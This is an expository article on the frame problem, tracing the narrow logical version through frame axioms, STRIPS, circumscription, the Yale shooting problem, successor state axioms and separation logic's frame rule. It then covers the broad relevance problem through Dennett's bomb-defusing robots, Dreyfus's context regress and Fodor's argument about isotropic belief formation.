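# The frame problem and modular approximate solutions in learning agents

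## What is the frame problem?

The frame problem is a difficulty in artificial intelligence (AI) and the philosophy of mind about what an agent, meaning anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them, has to work out when it acts. Most actions change a few things and leave nearly everything else as it was. People take this for granted, but a machine that reasons by formal logic cannot. In the 1960s, computer scientists found that describing what stays the same took far more formulas than describing what changes. Philosophers later used the name for the larger puzzle of how any agent, including a human, notices the consequences of its actions that matter without first going through all those that don't.

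### Painting and moving

The example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* needs only two rules:

- After someone paints object x with colour c, x has colour c.
- After someone moves object x to position p, x is at position p.

Suppose that object A is red and in the house. Someone paints it blue and then carries it into the garden. Anyone would expect A to still be blue. The moving rule implies that A is in the garden, and the painting rule implies that A is blue when the painting ends, but neither rule specifies how moving affects colour. Both rules would hold even in a world where objects turn green whenever someone carries them outdoors. Deduction yields only conclusions that hold in every world consistent with the premises, so it cannot establish that A is still blue.

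The gap is easier to see in the situation calculus, a logical notation that attaches each changeable fact to a situation, a snapshot of the world at one moment. Call the situation after the painting s1 and the situation after the move s2. The two rules give:

- colour(A, s1) = blue
- position(A, s2) = garden

No formula connects colour(A, s2) with colour(A, s1). To connect them, someone has to add a *frame axiom*, a formula stating that a given action leaves a given property unchanged. This example needs two:

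- If x had colour c before a move, x has colour c after it.
- If x was at position p before a painting, x is at position p after it.

Now colour(A, s2) equals colour(A, s1), which is blue, so the proof succeeds. In *The Frame Problem Today* (1987), the computer scientist John McCarthy needed four frame axioms for the same two actions because his world contained more than one block. His axioms also had to state that moving one block doesn't move the others, and that painting one doesn't change the colours of the others.

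Four formulas are easy to write, but larger domains need many more. Most actions leave most properties unchanged, and nearly every pair of an action and a property needs a frame axiom to state this. With M actions and N properties, that makes almost M × N axioms. For example, 100 actions and 1,000 properties, a modest number for a household robot, make 100,000 pairs. If each action changes five properties, 500 of those pairs are real effects and the other 99,500 need frame axioms.

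A few general laws can't replace all these formulas. For instance, the law that whatever is blue stays blue is false because, as the philosopher Daniel Dennett points out in *Cognitive Wheels*, people can paint blue things red. So blueness needs one formula for moving an object, another for picking it up, another for giving it away, and so on through the list of actions.

A modern computer could easily store 99,500 short formulas, but Gryz (2013), in *The Frame Problem in Artificial Intelligence and Philosophy*, gives other reasons to be dissatisfied with frame axioms. Searching through them slows a system down. People also don't reason this way. Someone who lifts one block off another doesn't stop to recall that the lower block is as far from the Sun as before. And frame axioms hold only in some circumstances. The axiom that lifting block B leaves the top of block C clear is normally true,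 but it is false if lifting B causes block D to land on C. McCarthy also wanted machines to learn facts one at a time, as people do, and fit them in with what they already knew. But with frame axioms, a machine that learns of its 1,001st property may need up to 100 new formulas before it can use that property.

McCarthy and Patrick Hayes first set out the problem in 1969. They were trying to prove that a person who looks up a number in the telephone book and dials it will get into conversation with the person at the other end. To complete the proof, they had to add a premise that someone who has a telephone still has it after looking up a number. The name comes from the frames of reference of physics, according to McCarthy's notes *The Frame Problem in the 1980s* (1980). The idea was to treat the independent aspects of the world like coordinates, so that an action changes some of them and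 leaves the rest unchanged. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, logicians have since more or less solved this version of the problem, though they needed new kinds of logic and some strong assumptions.

### Three questions under one name

Philosophers began to widen the problem in 1978, when Dennett asked how a creature with many beliefs can update them as it acts so that they stay roughly true to the world. In 1983 Jerry Fodor, a philosopher of mind, asked a similar question about how a robot's program determines which beliefs to re-examine once the robot has begun some course of action. Neither question mentions formal logic or is primarily about non-effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore distinguishes several problems that had come to share the name. Three matter most, and solving one may not help with the others.

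The *representation* question is how to describe an action's effects without also listing everything the action leaves unchanged. This is the paint-and-move difficulty, and a compact notation would solve it.

The question of *computation* is how to work out what an action changes without also working through what it doesn't. A compact notation does not guarantee a short calculation. Suppose a robot has moved various blocks 1,000 times and needs to know whether a certain block is still red. If it reasons about one move at a time, it needs about 1,000 steps. In the notes to *The Frame Problem Today*, McCarthy observed that a richer notation can cut this to one step by using a general theorem that no sequence of moves affects any colour. He added that if actions affected properties at random, with no natural classes of actions or properties, the robot might have to trace every property through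 the entire sequence, which people couldn't easily do either. Efficient computation therefore depends partly on whether the effects of actions fall into patterns that an agent can exploit.

The question of *relevance* is how an agent knows which effects of an action matter. Suppose a robot takes a teacup out of a cupboard. The cup's location changes, but the room's temperature and the teapot's location do not. If a spoon was resting in the cup, the spoon has moved too. A program that updates only the cup's location does very little work but gets the spoon's location wrong. A program that checks every entry will find the spoon, but if it knew about as much as a person does, checking would take a very long time and would have to start again after every movement. The designer wants the robot to check for spoons and ignore the teapot, but it is not obvious how the robot could tell which is relevant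 before looking.

Dennett argued that more knowledge would not by itself remove this last difficulty. Even an agent that knows the correct probability of every effect of every action open to it must still find the one effect that matters before time runs out. He wrote that a "walking encyclopedia will walk over a cliff" unless its design brings up the right facts at the right moment. McCarthy objected in his *Reaction to Dennett's 1982 Cognitive Wheels* (1985) that an encyclopedia won't even walk, because knowledge does nothing without a mechanism that uses it. That is true, but it supports Dennett more than it undermines him, because he was asking what such a mechanism could be like.

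### The quarrel over the name

Several of the people who had worked on the logical problem objected to philosophers' broader use of the term. According to Lormand's *Frame Problem* (1998), Hayes and the AI researcher Drew McDermott protested that the philosophers' issues had no connection with the original one. Gryz quotes Hayes as saying, "Fodor doesn't know the frame problem from a bunch of bananas." On this view, only the question of representation is the frame problem, and the other questions should have different names. McCarthy agreed. In *Reaction to Dennett's 1982 Cognitive Wheels*, he proposed keeping the name for the narrow problem, and he liked McDermott's phrase "the prediction problem" for the general one.

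Dennett knew that he was appropriating someone else's term, and apologised for it. He used it for the larger problem, which Hayes had called "the whole pudding" in correspondence. Dennett argued that if solutions to the narrow problem merely move a deeper difficulty to another part of the larger one, the name should go to that deeper, still unsolved difficulty.

One early solution was a convention that an action changes only what its description lists as changing, which removes the need for frame axioms. But in Dennett's example, a man carries a plate with a turkey sandwich on it from the kitchen to his chair. If the description of carrying lists only the plate, the convention leaves the sandwich in the kitchen. McCarthy had noticed something similar in *The Frame Problem in the 1980s*. When Pat goes from Palo Alto to Boston, McCarthy wrote, whether his wife, car and clothes go with him depends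 on whether he is moving house or taking a trip. More frame axioms won't help here, because someone or something has to determine which kind of going it is.

So Hayes was right about the history, and right that one can solve the representational problem without answering Fodor. But Dennett's condition still seems to be met, at least by this solution, because the designer no longer has to list non-effects but still needs a list of effects that varies with the circumstances.

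The quarrel did not settle the terminology. By 1993 the literature had a persistence problem, an inertia problem, a ramification problem, a relevance problem, a holism problem and many more. Harnad (1993), in *Problems, Problems*, remarked that the multiplication of names was itself reminiscent of a frame problem. Two labels are enough for most purposes, and Miracchi (2020), in *Updating the Frame Problem for AI Research*, draws a similar distinction between a "Narrow" and a "Generalized" problem. The *narrow frame problem* is how to represent an action's effects in logic without also writing out its non-effects. The *broad frame problem*, which covers both computation and relevance, is how an agent finds, in time to act, the consequences of an action that matter without examining all those that do not. Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, describes the broad problem as one of explaining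 how "non-magical systems" manage to be sensitive to what is relevant in a given context. The word "non-magical" is needed because describing a mechanism that picks out what matters is much harder than saying that an intelligent agent just sees it.

### Agents that learn

The designers of the early logical systems wrote their rules by hand. Researchers who work without logical formulas, as in some branches of robotics, seldom meet the narrow problem, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Philosophers' interest in the broad problem faded in the 1990s, along with the ambition to build generally intelligent machines. Miracchi argues that the return of that ambition is a reason to take the problem up again. Stating the broad problem for a machine that learns requires a few more terms.

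A *state variable*, which logicians call a fluent, is one property of the world that can change, such as where the cup is or the colour of A. The *state* of the world is the value of all these variables at one moment. *Context* means the features of a situation that determine what an action will do and which of its effects matter. When a robot lifts a cup, the context includes whether there is a spoon in the cup and why the robot is lifting it.

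A *world model* is the part of an agent that predicts the next state from the present state and an action. The painting and moving rules, together with their frame axioms, are a very small world model. A *policy* is the rule by which an agent picks its actions. An agent can have a policy without a world model. A thermostat, for example, switches the heating on below 19 degrees without predicting anything. A chess program that searches ahead has both, since it uses a model of the game to choose its move. A *learning agent* adjusts its policy, its world model or both from experience. Nobody tells it that moving a cup doesn't change the colour of the walls, so it has to learn this, or at least come to behave as though it had.

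Finally, a *module* is a component that handles a limited range of contexts and uses only part of the agent's information. A kitchen robot might have a module for carrying open vessels that uses the vessel's tilt, the level of the liquid and the position of any obstacles, but has no access to the date or the colour of the teapot. The missing information usually wouldn't matter. But if somebody balanced a spoon across the rim, the robot would probably drop the spoon, because the module has no variable for it.

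A learning agent might still function adequately with many such modules, each approximately right within its own contexts and none having to predict everything. The broad frame problem would then have no general solution, but the agent might keep it manageable.

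## How did logicians solve the narrow version, and what did they assume?

One early solution avoided logic. STRIPS, a planning program for a robot at the Stanford Research Institute, assumed that an action changes only what its description lists as changing, the same convention that left Dennett's turkey sandwich in the kitchen. Nilsson and Fikes (*STRIPS*, 1970) designed the program partly in response to an earlier planner by Cordell Green, which did everything by proving theorems. Green's planner needed a special axiom stating that objects stay where they are when the robot moves. After each step of a possible plan, it might have to prove again that a box was still in its place.

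STRIPS stores a list of facts about the world. Each action has a precondition, a *delete list* of facts that stop being true and an *add list* of facts that become true. If the robot goes from a to b, the program deletes "the robot is at a" and adds "the robot is at b". Every other fact stays on the list, and the program doesn't have to prove that it's still true. The AI researcher Drew McDermott later called this the "sleeping dog" strategy.

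Even in this simple scheme, facts that the program derived from other facts needed extra care. Suppose the program has inferred from the positions of two boxes that they are next to each other, and the robot then pushes one of them away. The delete list for pushing contains the box's old position but not the fact that the boxes are neighbours, so the program would wrongly keep that fact. Nilsson and Fikes therefore recorded which basic facts each derived fact depended on, so that the program could detect when a derived fact was no longer supported.

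The STRIPS rule is part of the program's updating procedure, so a proof cannot use it as a formula. *Reasoning about Action* (Vo and Foo, 2011) points out that STRIPS often cannot express what a designer knows about more complicated domains, such as those with simultaneous actions or observations made at different times. Logicians wanted to state the rule in logic.

### Defaults and the Yale shooting problem

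Logicians wanted to state the *common sense law of inertia*, the rule that an action leaves a property unchanged unless there is evidence that it doesn't. Classical logic cannot express this rule because it is *monotonic*, which means that adding a premise never removes a conclusion. Suppose the premises imply that object A is still blue after someone moves it to the garden, but we then learn that A landed in a pot of red paint. A person would stop believing that A is blue. In classical logic, "A is blue" still follows from the old premises and "A is red" follows from the new ones, so the theory contradicts itself. The designer could write the paint pot into the law as an exception, but would then have to think of every other exception too.

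Around 1980, several researchers developed *non-monotonic* logics, in which a new premise can remove an old conclusion. In Raymond Reiter's default logic, a rule can have the form "if x was in the room before, and it is consistent to suppose that x is in the room now, conclude that x is in the room now". Lifschitz's *The Dramatic True Story of the Frame Default* gives the example of Alice, who is in a room when Bob enters it. The rule implies that Alice is still there. A matching rule for people outside the room implies that Carol is still outside, but it doesn't apply to Bob, because supposing that he is still outside is inconsistent with his having just come in.

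John McCarthy's version, *circumscription*, starts from a law that allows exceptions: a fact that holds before an action also holds after it, unless the fact is "abnormal" with respect to that action. A model is a possible world that fits the premises, and it is minimal if no otherwise comparable model has only some of its abnormalities. A conclusion follows if it is true in every minimal model.

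This sounds like what common sense does. But Hanks and McDermott (1986), in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, found that it fails on a very short story, which became known as the Yale shooting problem. Someone loads a gun, waits for a while and then shoots at a person whom later writers call Fred. The premises are:

- Fred is alive at the start.
- After someone loads the gun, it is loaded.
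- If someone shoots while the gun is loaded, Fred is dead afterwards, and his being alive is abnormal with respect to that shooting.
- Any fact that is not abnormal with respect to an action persists through it.

Reasoning forwards in time gives the expected result. Nothing in the premises makes loading or waiting abnormal for any fact, so Fred stays alive and the gun stays loaded until the shot. The shot kills him, and his death is the only abnormality.

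We can also reason backwards, starting from the assumption that Fred's being alive is normal with respect to the shooting, so that he survives. Then the gun can't have been loaded at the time of the shooting. But it was loaded just after the loading, so it must have stopped being loaded during the wait. This model also has one abnormality: the gun's being loaded is abnormal with respect to waiting.

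| | Expected model | Unwanted model |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | Fred alive | Fred alive |
| After loading | Fred alive, gun loaded | Fred alive, gun loaded |
| After waiting | Fred alive, gun loaded | Fred alive, gun unloaded |
| After shooting | Fred dead | Fred alive |
| Abnormality | Fred's life ends at the shot | The gun unloads itself during the wait |

Neither model's set of abnormalities contains the other's, so both models are minimal. The logic therefore yields only what is true in both, that Fred is either alive or dead after the shot.

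Hanks and McDermott found the same two outcomes when they rewrote the story in default logic. One proposed repair, by Yoav Shoham, was to prefer models in which abnormalities happen as late as possible. That preference selects the model in which Fred dies. But Hanks and McDermott noted that if several years passed before the shot, it would be reasonable to assume that the gun was no longer loaded. They also complained that this preference now determined the conclusions, and that the general-purpose axioms of circumscription had become "hopefully harmless decorations".

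Their result discredited Reiter's approach as well, though perhaps unfairly. Lifschitz points out that their default-logic version used McCarthy's abnormalities instead of Reiter's own default for the frame problem, which was still untested. Hudson Turner later got the expected answer from default logic by replacing the story's if-then statements with one-way rules. Such a rule allows the inference from a loaded gun and a shot to Fred's death, but not from Fred's survival to an unloaded gun, so the unwanted model never arises.

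One-way rules also have a drawback, because reasoning backwards is sometimes right. Someone who parks a car and returns to find it gone should conclude that something happened to it in the meantime. Vo and Foo object that it is unclear how Turner's formulation could handle such surprises.

### One axiom for each property

In 1991 Reiter published a different solution in ordinary monotonic logic, building on work by Edwin Pednault, Andrew Haas and Lenhart Schubert. He specified what could change each property, rather than using frame axioms to state what each action leaves unchanged.

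Brachman and Levesque (2005), in *Actions*, a set of lecture slides, use the property of being broken. The designer first lists the ways in which it can change:

- Dropping a fragile object breaks it.
- A bomb that explodes next to an object breaks it.
- Repairing an object makes it unbroken.

Next comes the *completeness assumption*, that this list contains every cause of the change. If an object was intact before an action and is broken after it, then either someone dropped it and it was fragile, or a bomb exploded next to it. If it was broken and is now intact, someone repaired it. Any other action must have left the object as it was, so these two statements do the work of all the frame axioms for being broken. Reiter combined them with the list of causes in a single formula, where ≡ means "if and only if":

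x is broken after a ≡ (a drops x and x is fragile) or (a explodes a bomb next to x) or (x was broken and a does not repair x)

Every property gets a formula with the same structure, called a *successor state axiom*:

F after a ≡ (a makes F true) or (F held and a does not make F false)

The formula can be short because the variable a stands for any action. It also requires that no action make F both true and false, and that different names refer to different actions, since otherwise "wait" and "repair" could name the same action.

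The household robot described earlier has 100 actions and 1,000 properties. Brachman and Levesque allow two frame axioms for each pair of an action and a property, because a property can stay true or stay false. Being broken therefore needs about 200 frame axioms, and the whole domain needs about 200,000. Reiter's method needs one successor state axiom for each property, or 1,000 for the domain, plus 100 axioms for the actions' preconditions. The successor state axioms aren't especially long either. If each action changes five properties, all 1,000 together cover only 500 effects.

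The Yale shooting problem also disappears. The gun is loaded after an action if and only if either the action loads it, or it was already loaded and the action does not unload it. Waiting doesn't unload a gun, so the gun is still loaded when someone fires it, and Fred dies. This follows by ordinary deduction, without comparing models.

This solution depends on the completeness assumption, which Vo and Foo call "domain omniscience" because the reasoner must know every way in which a property can change. Suppose a cat knocks a vase off a shelf while the robot is walking to the door. The robot's axioms don't list walking as a cause of breakage, so they imply that the vase is intact. In one way this is worse than the original problem, because a robot that lacked a frame axiom was only unable to prove that the vase was intact, while one with a successor state axiom can prove it even when it is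 false.

If the designer later adds cats to the list, a person or program has to regenerate the axiom for being broken, and the old conclusion about the vase no longer follows. New information can therefore still invalidate conclusions, as in a non-monotonic logic, but this happens by rewriting the axioms rather than by reasoning within them.

### Indirect effects and endless preconditions

Even a designer who has considered every action will probably miss some causes, because actions have indirect effects. This is the *ramification problem*, which *On Action Theory Change* (2014) traces to work by Finger in 1987. Driving a truck to a depot, for instance, also moves every package in the truck and everything inside the packages. Listing these effects separately for trucks, trains and wheelbarrows would be tedious. *Compiling Causal Theories to Successor State Axioms and STRIPS-Like Systems*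 (Lin, 2011) notes the appeal of instead stating a general constraint that applies whatever the action, such as that a package in a truck is wherever the truck is.

Constraints conflict with successor state axioms. If the axiom for a package's position mentions only carrying the package, it implies that the package is still at the warehouse after the drive, while the constraint implies that it is at the depot. *Reasoning about Noisy Sensors and Effectors in the Situation Calculus* (Bacchus, Halpern and Levesque, 2018) explains that a constraint can contain hidden effects missing from the designer's list, which makes the completeness assumption false. The paper avoids this problem by assuming that its domains have no such constraints.

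Dropping the package's axiom and relying on the constraint alone doesn't work, because the constraint would also hold if the package had fallen out of the truck on the way. The logic also needs a way to favour one outcome over the other. *Alternating Abduction and Planning over Temporal Dynamic Knowledge Graphs* (2026) describes a system that derives indirect effects from general constraints. If an action gives an object property B when it already has property A, and nothing can have both, the system reports the inconsistency but doesn't repair it.

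The constraints don't specify the direction of causation. *Tractable Epistemic Reasoning with Functional Fluents, Static Causal Laws and Postdiction* (2014) repeats an example by Norman McCain and Hudson Turner about a turkey named Fred. Dead turkeys don't walk, so killing Fred stops him walking. In classical logic, "if Fred is dead, he isn't walking" is equivalent to "if Fred is walking, he isn't dead", even though making Fred walk would not bring him back to life.

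Lin's system uses causal rules, which work in only one direction. One such rule is that a package's being in a truck at a location causes the package to be at that location. For each action, the system first writes a provisional axiom that relates the new value of a property to both old and new values of others. For driving the truck to the depot, this would be roughly:

the package is at the depot afterwards ≡ (the package is in the truck afterwards and the truck is at the depot afterwards) or (the package was at the depot and nothing has caused it to leave)

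The system then eliminates the new values from the right-hand side. Driving puts the truck at the depot and doesn't change what is in it, so the package is at the depot afterwards if and only if it was in the truck or already at the depot. This is a successor state axiom that nobody had to write by hand. However, the system has to write out its rules for every individual package and truck before it can solve them. The designer also still has to know all the causal rules, though a complete list of them is usually much shorter than a complete list of effects.

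A similar rule would solve Dennett's sandwich example: whatever is on a plate moves with the plate. The rule fails if the plate tilts, a dog takes the sandwich first, or the sandwich is stuck to the table. This illustrates the *qualification problem*, which McCarthy described in 1977: there is no obvious end to the conditions an action must meet to have its usual effect. Vo and Foo observe that most people who want to start a car check only that they have the key, not that the tailpipe is clear. In their shooting example, a shot kills its target only if the gun works, the shooter doesn't miss, the target isn't wearing a bulletproof jacket, and no alien interferes with the bullet.

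Vo and Foo show that such conditions can't all go into the action's precondition, because some prevent only one of the action's effects. A shot at someone in a bulletproof jacket still makes a loud noise and empties the cartridge. Each effect may therefore need its own endless list of conditions.

Successor state axioms cannot handle surprises of this kind. If a robot is certain that the gun was loaded when someone shot at Fred, and then sees Fred walking about, the observation contradicts the axioms, and in classical logic anything follows from a contradiction. The robot needs to assume that no unlisted obstacle is present and to drop the assumption when one turns up. Vo and Foo conclude that the qualification problem inherently requires non-monotonic logic, even if the frame problem does not. McCarthy applied circumscription to this problem too, in 1986, but it produced unwanted models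 much like the one in which the gun unloads itself.

### The frame rule

In software, a designer can sometimes know exactly what an action affects. A program stores its data in numbered memory cells, and a *pointer* is a value that gives the location of a cell. If two pointers give the same location, a change made through one is visible through the other. Older methods of proving programs correct treated memory as a single structure. *Uniqueness is Separation* (O'Connor, Linares Arévalo and Rizkallah, 2026) explains that after a change to any cell, the person writing the proof had to re-establish every fact about memory, including facts about unrelated cells.

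John Reynolds, Peter O'Hearn and others developed *separation logic* to avoid this. Its central principle, the *frame rule*, takes its name from the frame problem:

If {P} C {Q}, then {P * R} C {Q * R}

The formula {P} C {Q} means that if P is true of memory before program C runs, Q is true when C finishes. The star means that memory divides into two parts with no cells in common, one satisfying the statement on the left and the other satisfying the statement on the right. So a proof of {P} C {Q} remains valid when memory also contains a separate part described by R, and R is still true after C runs.

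Instituto Superior Técnico's *Software Specification* applies the rule to a program that writes 2 into cell x. We can easily prove that if x contains 0 beforehand, it contains 2 afterwards. The frame rule then implies that if a separate cell y contains 0 beforehand, it still contains 0 afterwards. The rule needs the star instead of an ordinary "and" because the star excludes the case where x and y are two names for one cell. In that case, "x contains 0 and y contains 0" would be true beforehand, but y would contain 2 afterwards. The rule also has a side condition, stated in MPI-SWS's *Basics of separation logic*, that C must not modify any program variable that R mentions.

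The set of cells that a program accesses is its *footprint*. More generally, the footprint of an action or module is the set of state variables that it reads or changes. Thanks to the frame rule, a proof about a program needs to mention only the footprint, however large the rest of memory is. *Separation Logic* (O'Hearn, 2019) gives the example of a program that deletes a branching structure called a tree. It deletes the left branch, then the right branch and finally the root. The proof for each branch doesn't mention the other branch, and the frame rule combines the results. Without the rule, the program's specification would have to include some version of frame axioms. The approach also works on a large scale. O'Hearn reports that Infer, a tool based on separation logic, was catching thousands of bugs a month at Facebook.

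This solution is both modular and exact, because the proof also establishes the footprint. In separation logic, {P} C {Q} is true only if C never touches a cell outside the part of memory that P describes, apart from cells it creates while running. Some programming languages enforce similar limits automatically. O'Connor and colleagues discuss one called Cogent, whose compiler normally rejects a program if two active references lead to the same changeable value. This lets them guarantee a condition they call "inertia", meaning that any cell outside a function's input and output footprints keeps its old value.

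The guarantee depends on enforcing the limits, but strict limits make some data structures impossible to write. Cogent therefore lets programmers include parts written in C, a less restrictive language, and Rust has "unsafe" blocks for a similar purpose. Someone must prove by hand that Cogent's C parts respect the footprint. Programs that use random numbers raise a different problem. According to *Safety, Relative Tightness and the Probabilistic Frame Rule* (2025), the original frame rule for such programs needed two side conditions that ordinary separation logic does not need.

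The kitchen robot's module for carrying open vessels also has a footprint. But when somebody balances a spoon across the rim of a cup, the positions of the spoon and the cup become linked, like two pointers to the same memory cell, and no compiler can forbid the physical link.

### Is the narrow problem solved?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the narrow problem as "more-or-less solved", citing a 1997 book by Murray Shanahan and Lifschitz's 2015 article. Shanahan's solution uses the event calculus, a logic of events and times, and can handle simultaneous actions and continuous change. It relies on circumscription, but in a form that usually amounts to assuming that the listed causes are the only ones. Unlike Reiter's 1991 solution, Shanahan's starts from a non-monotonic logic, but both depend on much the same assumption.

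Lifschitz traces Reiter's older default from 1980, when it was an untested idea, to 2001, when it was part of working software. It began to regain favour in 1987, when researchers discovered that rules in the programming language Prolog behave like Reiter's defaults. Later programs, called answer set solvers, could use such rules for planning. One result was the RCS Advisor, which checked whether the Space Shuttle could still manoeuvre if several elements of its reaction control system failed. Flipping a switch in that system directly affected only the switch, and the program derived the other effects from rules about how the system worked. Lifschitz adds that indirect effects would have been harder to handle by completing a list of causes.

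Logicians therefore seem to have answered the question that McCarthy and Hayes asked. Designers can describe what actions do without listing everything those actions leave unchanged, and several logics then yield the expected conclusions. Recent work takes this for granted. For example, *On the Size Complexity and Decidability of First-Order Progression* (2026) starts from one successor state axiom for each changeable property.

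But a system benefits from these solutions only if its designers build one in. *Qiana* (2026) uses the event calculus's axioms but not its circumscription, so it lacks the event calculus's solution to the frame problem. *ProRAC* (2025) uses language models to work out the results of actions, and relates the models' errors to the frame, ramification and qualification problems.

The narrow version is also solved only for domains where someone can supply a sufficiently complete list of causes or causal rules. That was a reasonable requirement for the Shuttle's control system, which engineers had designed and could describe switch by switch, but nobody has a comparable description of an everyday setting such as a kitchen with a cat in it.

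## Why does context make the relevant consequences hard to find?

Suppose a robot had a complete description of a kitchen, including the cat. It could in principle deduce everything an action would do there. But it would still face the broad frame problem, because it would have to pick out the few consequences that matter quickly enough to act on them. Dennett illustrated this difficulty with a story about three robots.

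### Three robots and a bomb

The robot R1 has to rescue its spare battery from a room where a time bomb will soon go off. The battery is on a wagon, so R1 pulls the wagon out of the room, but the bomb is on the wagon too. R1's stored facts include the bomb's position, but R1 never inferred from them that the bomb would come out with the battery. It missed a *side effect*, a consequence that was not the aim of the action. The ecologist Garrett Hardin made the general point that an action has more than one effect. According to Dennett, the STRIPS convention is also prone to missing side effects.

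The designers' next robot, R1D1, deduces the side effects of a plan before carrying it out. It proves that pulling the wagon won't change the colour of the walls. The bomb explodes as R1D1 starts to prove that the wheels will turn more times than there are wheels on the wagon. R1D1's logic is sound, but there are endless correct conclusions to draw, and logic gives it no reason to consider the bomb before the walls. Even if R1D1 knew the probability of every effect, it would still have to pick out the one for the bomb from thousands of others.

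So the designers build R2D1, which labels implications as relevant or irrelevant. R2D1 sits outside the room and does nothing. When the designers shout at it, it replies that it is busy ignoring thousands of irrelevant implications, putting each one on a list of things to ignore. Then the bomb goes off. R2D1's test of relevance might be perfect, but Deise (2008) points out in *Frame Problems, Fodor's Challenge, and Practical Reason* that R2D1 can apply the test only to implications it has already deduced. It therefore has to do all of R1D1's work and the labelling as well.

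The AI researcher Marvin Minsky had noticed the same difficulty in programs that reason by classical logic. Classical logic is monotonic, meaning that adding axioms never removes theorems, so a designer who adds axioms about relevance still gets all the unwanted theorems, "plus annoying statements about their irrelevancy". Dennett concluded that an agent must somehow ignore most of what it knows without examining it first.

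Faster hardware would probably not have saved R1D1. Deise describes results by Baral, Kreinovich and Trejo on how hard it is to find a plan of limited length that achieves a goal. If a program has a full description of the initial state and the effects of every action, it can quickly check a plan one action at a time. But finding a plan is NP-complete, which means that every known method that always succeeds can take a time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. If the description of the state is incomplete, the program needs a plan that works whatever the missing values are, and thirty unknown yes-or-no facts allow more than a billion possible states. If the program can also make observations as it goes and choose its next action accordingly, even checking a proposed solution is probably infeasible. These results concern the worst cases, which don't include pulling a wagon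 out of a room, but they are a good reason not to rely on exhaustive reasoning as a general strategy.

### Tea or a clean cupboard

The designers cannot simply list the relevant consequences of each action in advance, because the same consequence can matter in one situation and not in another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a robot that takes a teacup out of a cupboard. The cup moves in the same way whether the robot is making tea or cleaning the cupboard. When the robot is making tea, it matters that it can now fill the cup from the teapot, but when it is cleaning, it matters more that the shelf under the cup is now exposed.

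A list of relevant consequences would therefore need separate entries for each context, and the robot would have to recognise which context it was in. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that this leads to an infinite regress. In a passage that Wheeler quotes, Dreyfus imagines a program that has to identify two dots in a picture as eyes:

- To see the dots as eyes, the program must already have recognised the context as a face.
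- To recognise a face, it must have picked out features such as hair from among the shadows and highlights.
- To know that those features matter, it must have recognised a broader context, such as a domestic scene, in which faces are likely.
- To recognise a domestic scene, it must have treated the people in the picture as significant and not the clouds.

At each step the program needs the context to determine which features are relevant, but it has to identify the context from those same features. The household robot has the same problem. A cloth on the kitchen counter might be there because somebody wants the cupboard cleaned, or because somebody is drying cups. To tell which, the robot needs information about what is going on in the kitchen.

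According to Wheeler, storing rules of thumb about what to consider doesn't obviously help, because the robot then has to choose the right one for its situation. If it uses another rule to choose, it has to choose that rule too. Wheeler also cites a related difficulty from Terence Horgan and John Tienson. A system is supposed to retrieve only the relevant facts, but it can't judge whether a stored fact is relevant until it has retrieved it.

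Minsky and Roger Schank tried to handle context with stored descriptions of typical situations, which Minsky called frames and Schank called scripts. A program with a script for making tea would automatically check whether the kettle contained water and assume that the floor would hold. Dennett thought such programs did well when events matched the script or differed from it in ways the designer had foreseen. Otherwise they usually couldn't recover, and behaved like insects whose fixed routines had gone wrong. He described the approach as an attempt to solve in advance the frame problems an agent was likely to meet. A collection of modules would likewise solve likely problems in advance. Dennett considered whether a person making a midnight snack relies on well-integrated routines for spreading mayonnaise, getting things out of the fridge and so on. He left open whether such routines would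 be enough, even for fairly mindless activities.

Dreyfus's regress need not go on forever. In *Reaction to Dennett's 1982 Cognitive Wheels*, McCarthy discusses a similar regress from a dialogue in which a tortoise keeps asking Achilles for a further justification for using a simple rule of logic. McCarthy thought Achilles should have replied that, whatever the justification, he used the rule because of the way he was built. A robot could likewise be built to respond to a few cues, such as movement or a spoken command, without needing a rule to identify them as relevant. That would stop the regress, but a fixed response to a cue will sometimes be wrong. Dreyfus made this complaint about Rodney Brooks's robots, which worked without a detailed central model of the world. He thought they responded only to fixed features of their surroundings and not to context.

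A system might also work out features and context together, using tentative guesses about each to improve the other. Someone solving a crossword similarly uses each answer to help find the ones that cross it, and usually finishes even though no answer was certain at the start. Wheeler's own proposal for coping with new contexts is a loosely similar system, in which each part's influence depends partly on the influence of many others. Dreyfus's argument is therefore strongest against programs that identify features, context and relevance by separate rules, one after another. Many early AI programs worked roughly this way.

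### Could any belief matter?

Jerry Fodor had a more general argument, which does not depend on how a program recognises its context. It relies on *encapsulation*, a limit on what information a component can use while it works. His standard example is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines look unequal because one has arrowheads pointing inwards and the other outwards. The lines still look unequal after the viewer has measured them and knows they are equal, so the visual system apparently can't use this knowledge.

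Fodor thought that perception consisted of encapsulated modules and that thinking did not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) gives his argument roughly as follows:

1. The mind's central systems, which do the thinking, form our beliefs.
2. Forming beliefs is an isotropic and Quinean process.
3. An encapsulated system cannot carry out an isotropic and Quinean process.
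4. So an encapsulated system cannot form our beliefs.
5. Modules are encapsulated.
6. So the central systems are not modules.

A process is *isotropic* if anything the agent believes could turn out to be relevant to it. Fodor's model was science. He wrote that "our botany constrains our astronomy", if only we can find the connection. Solar physics affected evolutionary theory, for example, when nineteenth-century estimates of the Sun's age seemed to leave too little time for species to evolve. Everyday tasks also have unexpected connections. The date is normally irrelevant to making tea, but it matters if the milk's use-by date was yesterday. The teapot's colour is normally irrelevant too, but it matters if somebody has said that the blue one leaks.

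The *Quinean* property, named after the philosopher W. V. Quine, concerns standards that apply to a whole system of beliefs. Suppose the robot finds that a biscuit tin is empty. It could conclude that its owner ate the biscuits or that a burglar did. The burglar explanation is less conservative because accepting it would mean revising beliefs about the locked door, the silent alarm and much else. But if the robot already believes that somebody broke a window during the night, the burglar explanation is easier to accept. How conservative or simple an explanation is depends on everything else the robot believes, so the robot can't judge this by inspecting the explanation alone.

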